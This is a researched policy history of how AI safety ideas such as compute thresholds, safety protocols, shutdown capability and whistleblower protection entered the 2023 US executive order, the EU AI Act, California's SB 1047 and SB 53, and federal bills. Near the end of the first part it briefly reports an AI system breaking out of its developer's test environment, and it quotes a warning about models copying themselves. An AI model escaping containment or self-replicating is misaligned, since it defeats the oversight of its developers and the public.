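# How AI safety proposals became bill text in California, Congress and the European Union

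## The bills, the communities and the evidence for a link

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Since 2023 lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several American states have written rules for the companies that build them. These rules often include a threshold of computing power above which duties begin, a written plan for testing a model for severe dangers, some role for outside testers or auditors, and protection for employees who report problems. One California bill added a duty to be able to switch the model off. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI systems, had proposed versions of several of these measures before any legislator took them up. It is harder to establish whether the laws came from those proposals.

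### Where the proposals appeared

Much of the early discussion is on three public websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, started LessWrong in 2009 for essays on reasoning, and AI later became one of its main subjects. In 2018, LessWrong's team opened the Alignment Forum, where approved members post technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. People in the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, discuss AI on the EA Forum, along with global health and animal welfare.

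The forums produce dated posts with arguments underneath, ranging from finished papers to half-formed suggestions. Very little of this material looks like statutory language. A post's date proves that an idea existed by that day, but not that a legislator's staff ever read the post.

Research institutes write for officials more directly. The Centre for the Governance of AI, founded in Oxford, publishes policy papers. The Institute for Law & AI publishes legal scholarship such as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which makes the case for regulating by computing power in terms a court or agency could use. Some nonprofits, including METR, test models and publish their methods and results.

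Advocacy groups write open letters, and sometimes bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both, along with a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged lawmakers not to wait for concrete harm.

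Another community is the safety and policy teams inside AI companies. They write safety frameworks, in which a developer promises to test its models for severe risks and act on the results. Companies occasionally write directly for legislators, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it proposed a transparency framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine such texts, treats Anthropic's proposal as a deliberate attempt to inform the state bills then under debate.

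### The legal texts

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* came first, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a total known as training compute), including how they protected the model and what their testers found. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

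The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the EU AI Act on 13 June 2024. It is in force and, as a regulation, binds companies directly in every member state. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on what the chapter's duties require.

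In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, in later versions, undergo outside audits. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers.

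New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, and by October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) had compared three state laws on frontier models.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would impose safety duties on large developers and override state laws on AI development for three years. They introduced its frontier-model part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that bill as pending in committee. Senators have been negotiating their own draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,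 2026) relays a Reuters report that this draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### How such texts come to be written

Only a member of the legislature can introduce a bill in California, and the state's Office of Legislative Counsel puts it into legal form. The idea often comes from a sponsor, an outside group that formally backs the bill and often helps draft it. Before each hearing, committee staff write a public analysis that names the sponsors. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California Action, whose background is in economic policy. The floor analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, by then called Encode,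 along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project, in place of the Action Fund.

A bill's sponsor isn't necessarily the source of every line, because committees also amend bills and sometimes write parts of them. An AI safety group sponsored SB 1047, but the record is unusually clear that the bill's definition of "artificial intelligence" came from elsewhere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted one definition across the dozens of AI bills before it, so it worked one out with Wiener and others, drawing on international formulations and one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

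A federal discussion draft is a text in the form of a bill that members of Congress publish for comment before introducing it. It has no number, and no committee can vote on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) still has an empty pair of brackets on its first page where the bill's purpose would go. Obernolte told reporters that he and his colleagues wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before formally introducing the bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

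The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Seven weeks later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used two tiers, each with a test of revenue and a test of spending on AI development over three years. The lower tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. In the announcement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill but named none of them. Comparing the draft with the bill therefore shows to within weeks when the change was made, but not who proposed it.

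The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes a regulation. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each amend the proposal, and negotiators for all three settle the final wording in largely closed meetings. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the chapter on general-purpose models came late in the process. CSIS reports that the EU's negotiators used the American order's compute threshold as a benchmark. For the Code of Practice, however, the Commission's AI Office appointed outside experts, some of them well-known AI researchers, to lead the drafting.

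### Four grades of evidence

With such different paper trails, a claim that some provision "came from" AI safety research can mean several things. Four grades keep them apart.

A **documented link** exists where the origin is stated by a drafter, by a sponsor or in the official record. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that reported in June 2025. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature credits the group with having "recommended sound principles for policy", and staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations". This is about the strongest evidence available here, but it traces the bill back only one step. The Working Group had its own sources, and the link from those sources to the group needs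 a separate grade.

**Shared wording** is the next grade down. The 2023 executive order defined a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 defined a cluster with the same phrase and the same two numbers, leaving out only the order's condition that the machines stand in a single data center. Two drafters don't hit on "transitively connected" independently. Copied words, plus dates, show the direction of travel. They don't identify who did the copying, or whether a third document stood in between. (For the order's other number, the 10^26 threshold, there is better evidence: the Senate committee's staff stated that SB 1047 used the same one.)

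An even weaker grade of evidence is **the same idea at an earlier date, with no link shown**. In July 2023, nearly four months before the order, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a paper on regulating frontier AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists it among the few works that had suggested thresholds based on training compute. The order cites no paper for its figure. These facts alone show only that the officials who drafted it could have used the idea. A memoir or a released email could raise the grade later.

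The last grade, **an older legal source**, counts against the hypothesis because it explains the provision without AI safety research. The EU has had a general directive on protecting whistleblowers since 2019, and CSIS points out that it covers the AI Act, so a lawyer who had never heard of AI safety would have arrived at the same protection. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents may be another case, since rules on data breaches and cyberattacks sometimes use the same period.

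A single clause can earn more than one grade, because one source doesn't rule out another. A whistleblower clause, for example, might take its form from employment law, while the reason for putting it in an AI bill might come from safety researchers.

### Why resemblance misleads

A paper can closely resemble a law without being its source. Heim and Koessler's well-known defence of compute thresholds, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, appeared in May 2024 and analyses thresholds that were already in the laws or bills. The executive order was seven months old by then, and SB 1047 had been before the California Senate since February. The AI Act still awaited its last formal approval, but the European Parliament had voted in March for a text containing the threshold. Heim and Koessler may still have influenced the laws in other ways. Heim had co-written earlier work on compute as a lever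 for regulation in 2023, and advice given in conversation leaves no dated record.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter from current and former AI company employees. The analysis also describes the bill's ban on retaliating against employees who go to the Attorney General. The letter did not produce that ban, because the ban was already in the 20 March version of the bill and the letter came out in June. Staff used the letter to explain why the bill mattered. Similarly, the pause letter and the extinction statement in the Senate's analysis show what staff had read and found persuasive, but neither is the source of a particular duty.

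The biggest problem is probably that two similar clauses may share a common source, with neither derived from the other. CSIS considered whether the American texts resemble the European ones because Brussels exported its rules, and concluded that this was unlikely. It says all the frameworks "evolved together" between the fall of 2023 and 2025 through overlapping groups of people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, backed SB 1047 and soon after the veto was chairing a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California Working Group's report and was a vice-chair on the Code. Many of the same nonprofits, some with the same funders, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few companies sent comments everywhere. CSIS's account is plausible, and the overlaps in personnel are documented.

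Finding a forum post that anticipated a clause is also weak evidence of a link. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and the forums hold many thousands of posts, so anyone who starts from a clause and looks backwards will nearly always find such a post.

### Epistemic communities and policy windows

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. He argued that officials facing a technical problem they don't understand turn to such networks, which then shape how governments see their own interests. The circle around Bengio and Bommasani looks much like such a community. The fit is imperfect because Haas's experts have an authoritative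 claim to knowledge in their field, while plenty of AI researchers disputed that the catastrophic risks were real, so legislators had to choose which experts to believe.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that problems, proposals and politics develop separately most of the time, and that a proposal gets its chance when the three briefly meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates tend to have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

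In 2018 California's Legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles that researchers and others had drawn up the year before. One warned that AI's risks could be catastrophic or existential. The resolution imposed no duties on developers. In 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, the Legislature voted on duties that carried penalties.

Policy windows can also produce less regulation than people expect. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws, the White House considered requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. The order issued in June made government review voluntary, CSIS reports. Representative Erin Houchin announced the FRONTIER Act during another such window, on 23 July, and pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment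 "just this week". The bill grew from a draft that had been public since 4 June, so the incident can help explain the bill's reception but not the origin of its main provisions.

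## How SB 1047 was written, amended and vetoed

Scott Wiener represents San Francisco, home to many people who build frontier models and many who fear them. The New York Times traced his idea for SB 1047 to a series of "A.I. salons" he attended there in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular in AI safety circles, quotes that report in his own history of the bill. Alexander also writes that someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch on the drive over, and months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart.

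In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which states what its sponsor hopes to legislate on but creates no duties. It called for safety standards for frontier models. In February 2024 he followed it with SB 1047, which specified the duties.

### Three sponsors and CalCompute

The bill's concern with catastrophe came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's texts and analyses, reproduces part of the group's letter to the Senate. In the letter, the group quoted the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and a warning from the testers at METR that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

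Encode Justice brought in young people and, late in the campaign, recruited more than a hundred actors from the union SAG-AFTRA. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Alexander quotes, observed that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI.

Economic Security California Action objected to the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It told the Senate that the three companies controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour their own businesses over smaller rivals. It therefore defended a clause that made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. Alexander's sources also credit the group with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics, startups and community groups could train models without a large company's backing. He writes that "some kind of deal" joined the group's wish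 list to the AI safety one. The launch announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, fits this account. Of the three sponsors' statements in it, only the one by Economic Security's director, Teri Olle, mentions CalCompute.

Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised the cluster, but amendments scaled it back. Early versions required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants and create it. The final version called only for a consortium to design a framework for one, and only if a later budget funded the work. Wiener dropped the requirement for uniform prices in August after startups and larger companies objected, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote as the Action Fund's policy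 counsel. SB 53 revived the CalCompute consortium in 2025.

The list of supporters in April 2024 shows how much the bill was an AI safety project. It includes Redwood Research, FAR AI, the Future of Life Institute, a training programme for alignment researchers, and student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. A council of ironworkers' unions and many small AI companies are also on the list.

### Who wrote the safety duties

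Accounts differ on who wrote the bill. Some say Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who founded the Center for AI Safety, wrote the original draft. Wiener said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order. Alexander's history doesn't settle the question. It relies on anonymous people in the campaign for the bill who wanted to tell their side of the story, and he only guesses at the Center's role, writing that he imagines it "provided some much-needed technical expertise". He reports no draft, meeting or message that shows Hendrycks writing any of the text.

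The texts partly support Wiener. The order supplied the bill's 10^26 figure and cluster definition. It also called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, while SB 1047 would have required them to check any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, meaning one subject to the bill's duties. In his launch announcement, Wiener presented the bill as a way for California to act while Congress was paralysed and the order's future was in doubt.

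But the order mostly required developers of large models to report what they were doing. It didn't make them judge a model's safety before training it, keep the means to shut it down, or pay if they had been careless, as SB 1047 would have. Wiener told the Senate that these duties followed best practices that leading developers had pioneered. In the launch announcement, Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". SB 294 came out about six weeks before the order, so Wiener already meant to regulate frontier models by the time the order was issued.

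Most likely, the order determined which models the bill would cover, while the duties came from the sponsors and the researchers around them, with company practice as a model. The Action Fund's sponsorship of the bill is documented, but there is much weaker evidence that Hendrycks personally wrote it.

### The safety determination before training

The central requirement in the version of 20 March, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, was that the developer judge before training began whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the planned model would have a hazardous capability. A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause one of the disasters listed in the bill. In making this judgement, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and assume that outsiders would modify the model later.

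A developer that could make this "positive safety determination" certified it and was exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to put protections in place before training, including a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it had to add further safeguards before release, and it could not release the model if the risk was still unreasonable.

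The determination was the closest SB 1047 came to the view, held by many AI safety researchers, that developers should have to show a model is safe, starting before it exists. Wiener softened this requirement in stages. In the spring he renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and by 5 June a developer needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would have no hazardous capability.

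The California Chamber of Commerce then objected to the exemption as a whole. It argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they couldn't train a model until they knew what it was capable of, but could find that out only by training it. This overstated the problem, because the bill let developers train without the exemption if they had the safeguards in place. Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the point persuasive. In June it removed the exemption, which was probably not the result the Chamber wanted. Every developer of a covered model would now need a safety protocol and a risk assessment, whatever it expected the model to do. The committee also reasoned that a bill that presumes models above a certain size to be risky shouldn't fully exempt some of them.

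An industry objection led to amendments that widened the bill's reach and removed the check developers had to pass before training. From June, the outright ban applied to using or releasing a dangerous model. Before training, the developer had to adopt a protocol that gave reasonable assurance it wouldn't produce one. In August, Wiener loosened the pre-training requirements again, letting developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that developers might not know in advance which tests they would need.

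The committee tightened other parts of the bill in June. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. After consulting the Merriam-Webster dictionary, staff worried that this only obliged a company to try its best, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition. They also closed a loophole that could have let a developer escape its duties by copying a finished model, unaltered, onto other machines. The analysis does not attribute either change to an outside group.

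### The new agency, and Anthropic's letter

The March version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology to review developers' certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations. In June the privacy committee amended the bill to let the Division accredit auditors and, from 2027, adjust the compute thresholds. The Division would then have decided who the bill covered and how strictly to apply it. To check that power, the committee placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models above the Division, with one seat each for industry, academia and the open-source community, whose members publish models for anyone to download and modify.

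On 23 July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. The company asked him to drop the Division and to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. It wanted the bill to deter carelessness by making developers liable for actual catastrophes. The quality of a developer's safety protocol would be one factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

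Wiener's amendments of 15 August made many of these changes. Calvin credits "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" without naming Anthropic, but *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the bill adopted some of the company's suggestions. The letter and the amendments match closely on the Division, on fines and on the use of safety protocols in court, so Anthropic very probably shaped all three. Others may have done so too, since Calvin also mentions stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead".

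The amended bill eliminated the Division and gave three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. It kept the Board and expanded it to nine members, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. AI safety advocates lost a specialist regulator but gained some public disclosure. Under the earlier text, developers would have sent their safety protocols to the Division. With the Division gone, the bill instead required them to publish the protocols, with redactions, and to show the Attorney General the full text on request.

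The same round of amendments removed the threat of perjury. The spring versions had required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which startup founders and investors warned could send developers to prison. Wiener replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. This probably weakened the bill only slightly because, as Calvin noted, California law already deals with false documents that companies submit to public agencies.

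The change to fines mattered more. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A company might have owed a fine for lacking a safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. After August, fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court to order a company to stop, but the bill no longer listed shutdown or deletion of a model among the remedies.

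This change weakened the proposal considerably. People who worry about catastrophic risk want rules chiefly because nobody can undo a catastrophe or, if it is large enough, pay for the damage. A fine imposed after thousands of deaths helps only if fear of it made the company careful beforehand. Anthropic was betting that fear of a fine would make companies careful. Some advocates doubted it and, Kohler reports, called the amended bill a watered-down compromise.

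Anthropic wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom, saying that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Kohler describes this as "measured support". The company also warned that serious misuse of AI could be one to three years away. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Amendments weakened the basic duty on developers twice in six months. In March, developers had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. In June, they had to give reasonable assurance. In August, they had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, the bill's term for a catastrophe. Calvin defended the last change, arguing that models behave unexpectedly and no developer can foresee every harm.

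The central duty in the final bill, reasonable care, is the ordinary standard of negligence law. California's Civil Code already made people answer for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had opened its April analysis with that rule. A developer that carelessly caused a disaster might therefore have owed damages without SB 1047. The bill added that a court applying the standard would look at the quality of the developer's safety protocol and at how well the developer had investigated the risks. AI safety researchers had wanted developers to demonstrate safety, but the final bill instead set a duty that judges know how to apply and tied it to a written plan that the developer would have to produce.

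Wiener may not have seen this as much of a retreat. When he announced the bill in February, he described its aim as making companies "take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing serious harm".

### The fine-tuning limit

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, is common and may be done by someone other than the original developer. The bill had to specify who was then responsible for the result. In April a coalition of industry associations complained that it covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The June text set a threshold of 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original model. Anyone who used more than that for fine-tuning became a developer with duties of their own, and below the threshold the original developer stayed responsible.

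The Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, and admitted it doubted the number. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which committee staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The original developer would have to guarantee the safety of a model that other people could alter with a tiny fraction of the retraining the bill allowed. Staff saw no way to fix this with the evidence they had, so they let the Division revise the threshold from 2027.

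In August Wiener amended the bill to use spending as the test for whether someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer. Nobody who spent less than $10 million on computing power for the fine-tuning would count, and no agency could change the amount. Kohler reports that the limit reflected the concerns of the open-source community, which gained certainty from it. The committee had wanted to keep the question open until researchers knew more about how little retraining could make a safe model dangerous, and the permanent limit ruled that out. Another amendment limited original developers' liability to harm that their model had caused or "materially enabled".

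### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Two Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1.

Published figures for the final votes disagree. Alexander gives 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. The roll call on FastDemocracy names 48 Assembly members who voted yes, which favours the second set. Assembly members may add or change votes after the result is announced if the outcome stays the same, which may be why some counts are slightly off.

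On either count, the number of senators against the bill had risen from one to about nine, although Wiener had spent the summer making it milder. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had meanwhile come out against it, as had other members of California's delegation in Congress. The public, however, seems to have supported the bill. Alexander cites a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, in which Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25.

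### The veto and the argument about size

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, and thought California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

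Meeting Newsom's first complaint literally would require a wider law, and meeting his second would require a narrower one. His underlying point was that a legislature should regulate according to evidence of actual risk, and that the cost and quantity of computation are poor evidence of it.

Industry had made the argument about size months earlier. In April a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "equating model size to risk" made the bill both too broad and too narrow. Newsom may have taken the point from there, but nothing in his veto message shows it. The March version of the bill partly addressed the objection by also covering smaller models that were likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. The coalition said that nobody could tell what this meant in practice. The committee agreed that the definition was unclear.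 By June the clause was gone, and a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train. This change reassured startups but left the bill more open to the objection that Newsom gave for vetoing it.

Supporters of the bill harshly criticised the veto. Alexander doubted that anyone held Newsom's view, because opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that the bill would spare small developers and nobody had campaigned to include them. He considered a more generous reading, that the state should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, but rejected it because terrorists who adapt a model to build a weapon won't comply with California's rules. He attributed the veto to favours Newsom owed wealthy technology investors, but his evidence for this is circumstantial. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy,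 disclose it and follow it.

These replies answer Newsom's message better than they answer the bill's other critics. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website, acknowledged the amendments but argued that none could cure the bill's basic fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Alexander's point about terrorists is a fair answer to that. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Kohler reports that she said the bill imposed "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science. A developer would have had to take reasonable care against disasters that had never happened, using tests whose value nobody had established, and would have learned whether its care was enough only when a court decided.

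The bill's history partly supports Lofgren. The privacy committee couldn't say how much fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, and Calvin conceded that developers might not be able to name their tests in advance. Bengio answered that the bill didn't lock in immature methods because it let each developer write its own protocol. That is true, and it would have let practice improve as the science did, but a company in 2025 couldn't have determined from the bill what a court would accept.

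Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because few people would build on a model that its developer might switch off. Newsom announced a group of AI advisers on the day of the veto and named her first. She later co-led the Working Group whose recommendations Wiener used for SB 53.

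## Compute thresholds

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 concerned its compute threshold. The executive order and the EU AI Act already had one, and SB 53 has one too. Lawmakers need to distinguish a restaurant chain's chatbot from a system that might help someone build a weapon. Companies need to know which rules apply before they pay for training, and they can calculate a model's compute in advance. But compute is a poor measure of danger, as its leading proponents admitted early on.

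### Measuring compute, then governing it

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Later measurements gave a slower rate. Heim and Koessler put the growth at roughly fourfold a year since 2010, or one doubling every six months.

Scaling laws made these measurements useful to regulators. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, also working with OpenAI, showed that a language model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers can therefore forecast a model's loss from its planned compute. Its abilities are much harder to forecast, because a small improvement in loss sometimes comes with a sudden jump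 in a particular skill.

Meanwhile a few writers were asking whether governments could regulate AI through compute. Tim Hwang argued in 2018 that hardware gives governments a means of controlling AI that software doesn't, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Lennart Heim posted a series on compute to LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2021. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might use records kept on the chips to check whether a company had done a large training run. That same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a limit on the compute anyone could use for training, and for governments to lower it as algorithms improved. His proposal is the closest in form to the later statutes, but it would have banned training above the limit, while the statutes mostly use a threshold to decide who has to test, report and publish.

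### A figure in an appendix

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, defines frontier models in its main argument by capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. It gives a numerical compute threshold only outside that argument. The paper acknowledges that, under its definition, a regulator would have to judge whether a model was dangerous before knowing whether the rules applied to it. Some of its authors preferred to cover any development that advanced the frontier, for example by using more compute than any model in use.

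An appendix to the paper lists several ways to turn the concept into law, but gives no definite recommendation. One option is to treat any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. A page later, the same figure appears as a possible threshold below which all models would be exempt. The authors cared a good deal about that exemption because they wanted small and academic developers to be certain that the rules would not apply to them. A footnote estimates that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more.

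Anderljung and colleagues also anticipated most of the later problems. Algorithms improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model, and a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They worried that a developer might openly release a model just under the threshold for someone else to train past it, and raised the possibility of light duties for open models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold. They also considered covering only models likely to outperform those already shown to be safe, but a new algorithm or a better dataset can make a smaller model the more dangerous one.

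### Who chose 10^26 and 10^25

The executive order used the same figure, 10^26, that October. A matching number is only slightly better evidence of a link than a matching idea alone. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model had reached 10^26 as late as September 2024. An official who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one would have looked for the first round number above the existing models, which was 10^26.

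Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told ABC News that the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order, but did not attribute it to anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* had two dozen authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so officials could have learned of the number from the companies as easily as from the paper.

The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was one way to address the complaint that small, specialised models can also be dangerous. SB 1047 did not include a lower threshold for these models, and Newsom later made the same complaint in his veto message.

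The EU's negotiators used the American threshold as their benchmark and set theirs at one-tenth of it, 10^25. That figure covered some models already on sale, whereas the American order would apply to models that companies had yet to finish. The resemblance between the two thresholds doesn't show who proposed the lower figure in the negotiations.

California's threshold has the clearest origin. Senate staff stated that SB 1047 used the order's threshold, and SB 53 kept it. In the summer of 2024 Wiener defended the choice in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, calling the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that existing evidence had shown to be unable to cause critical harm. The 2023 appendix made the same argument for exempting models, though Wiener may not have read it. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, had asked on a podcast what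 would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size.

### Older limits on computing power

The United States and its allies controlled exports of fast computers to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, long before language models caused concern. By the 1990s, American rules measured a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, and officials had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers reached it. In 1999, Apple advertised that its new desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the controls. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, based on the chips' processing speed and how fast they exchange data.

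The order's test for computing clusters uses the same measures, a speed of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network speed. Export control is a likely source of that clause, and an export lawyer could have drafted it without AI safety research. The 10^26 threshold measures the total computation used to train a model, rather than what a machine can do, which is what export rules limit. The scaling research and the writing on compute governance better explain that threshold.

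Kevin Wolf has worked in both traditions. He ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same threshold in an export rule, which would have required licences to export the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

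### Working out a model's compute

For a language model, a standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

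6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This model is nine times over the European line and 10 per cent short of the American one. Another 3.4 trillion tokens would push it past 10^26, though nobody should expect it to become noticeably more dangerous at that point. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

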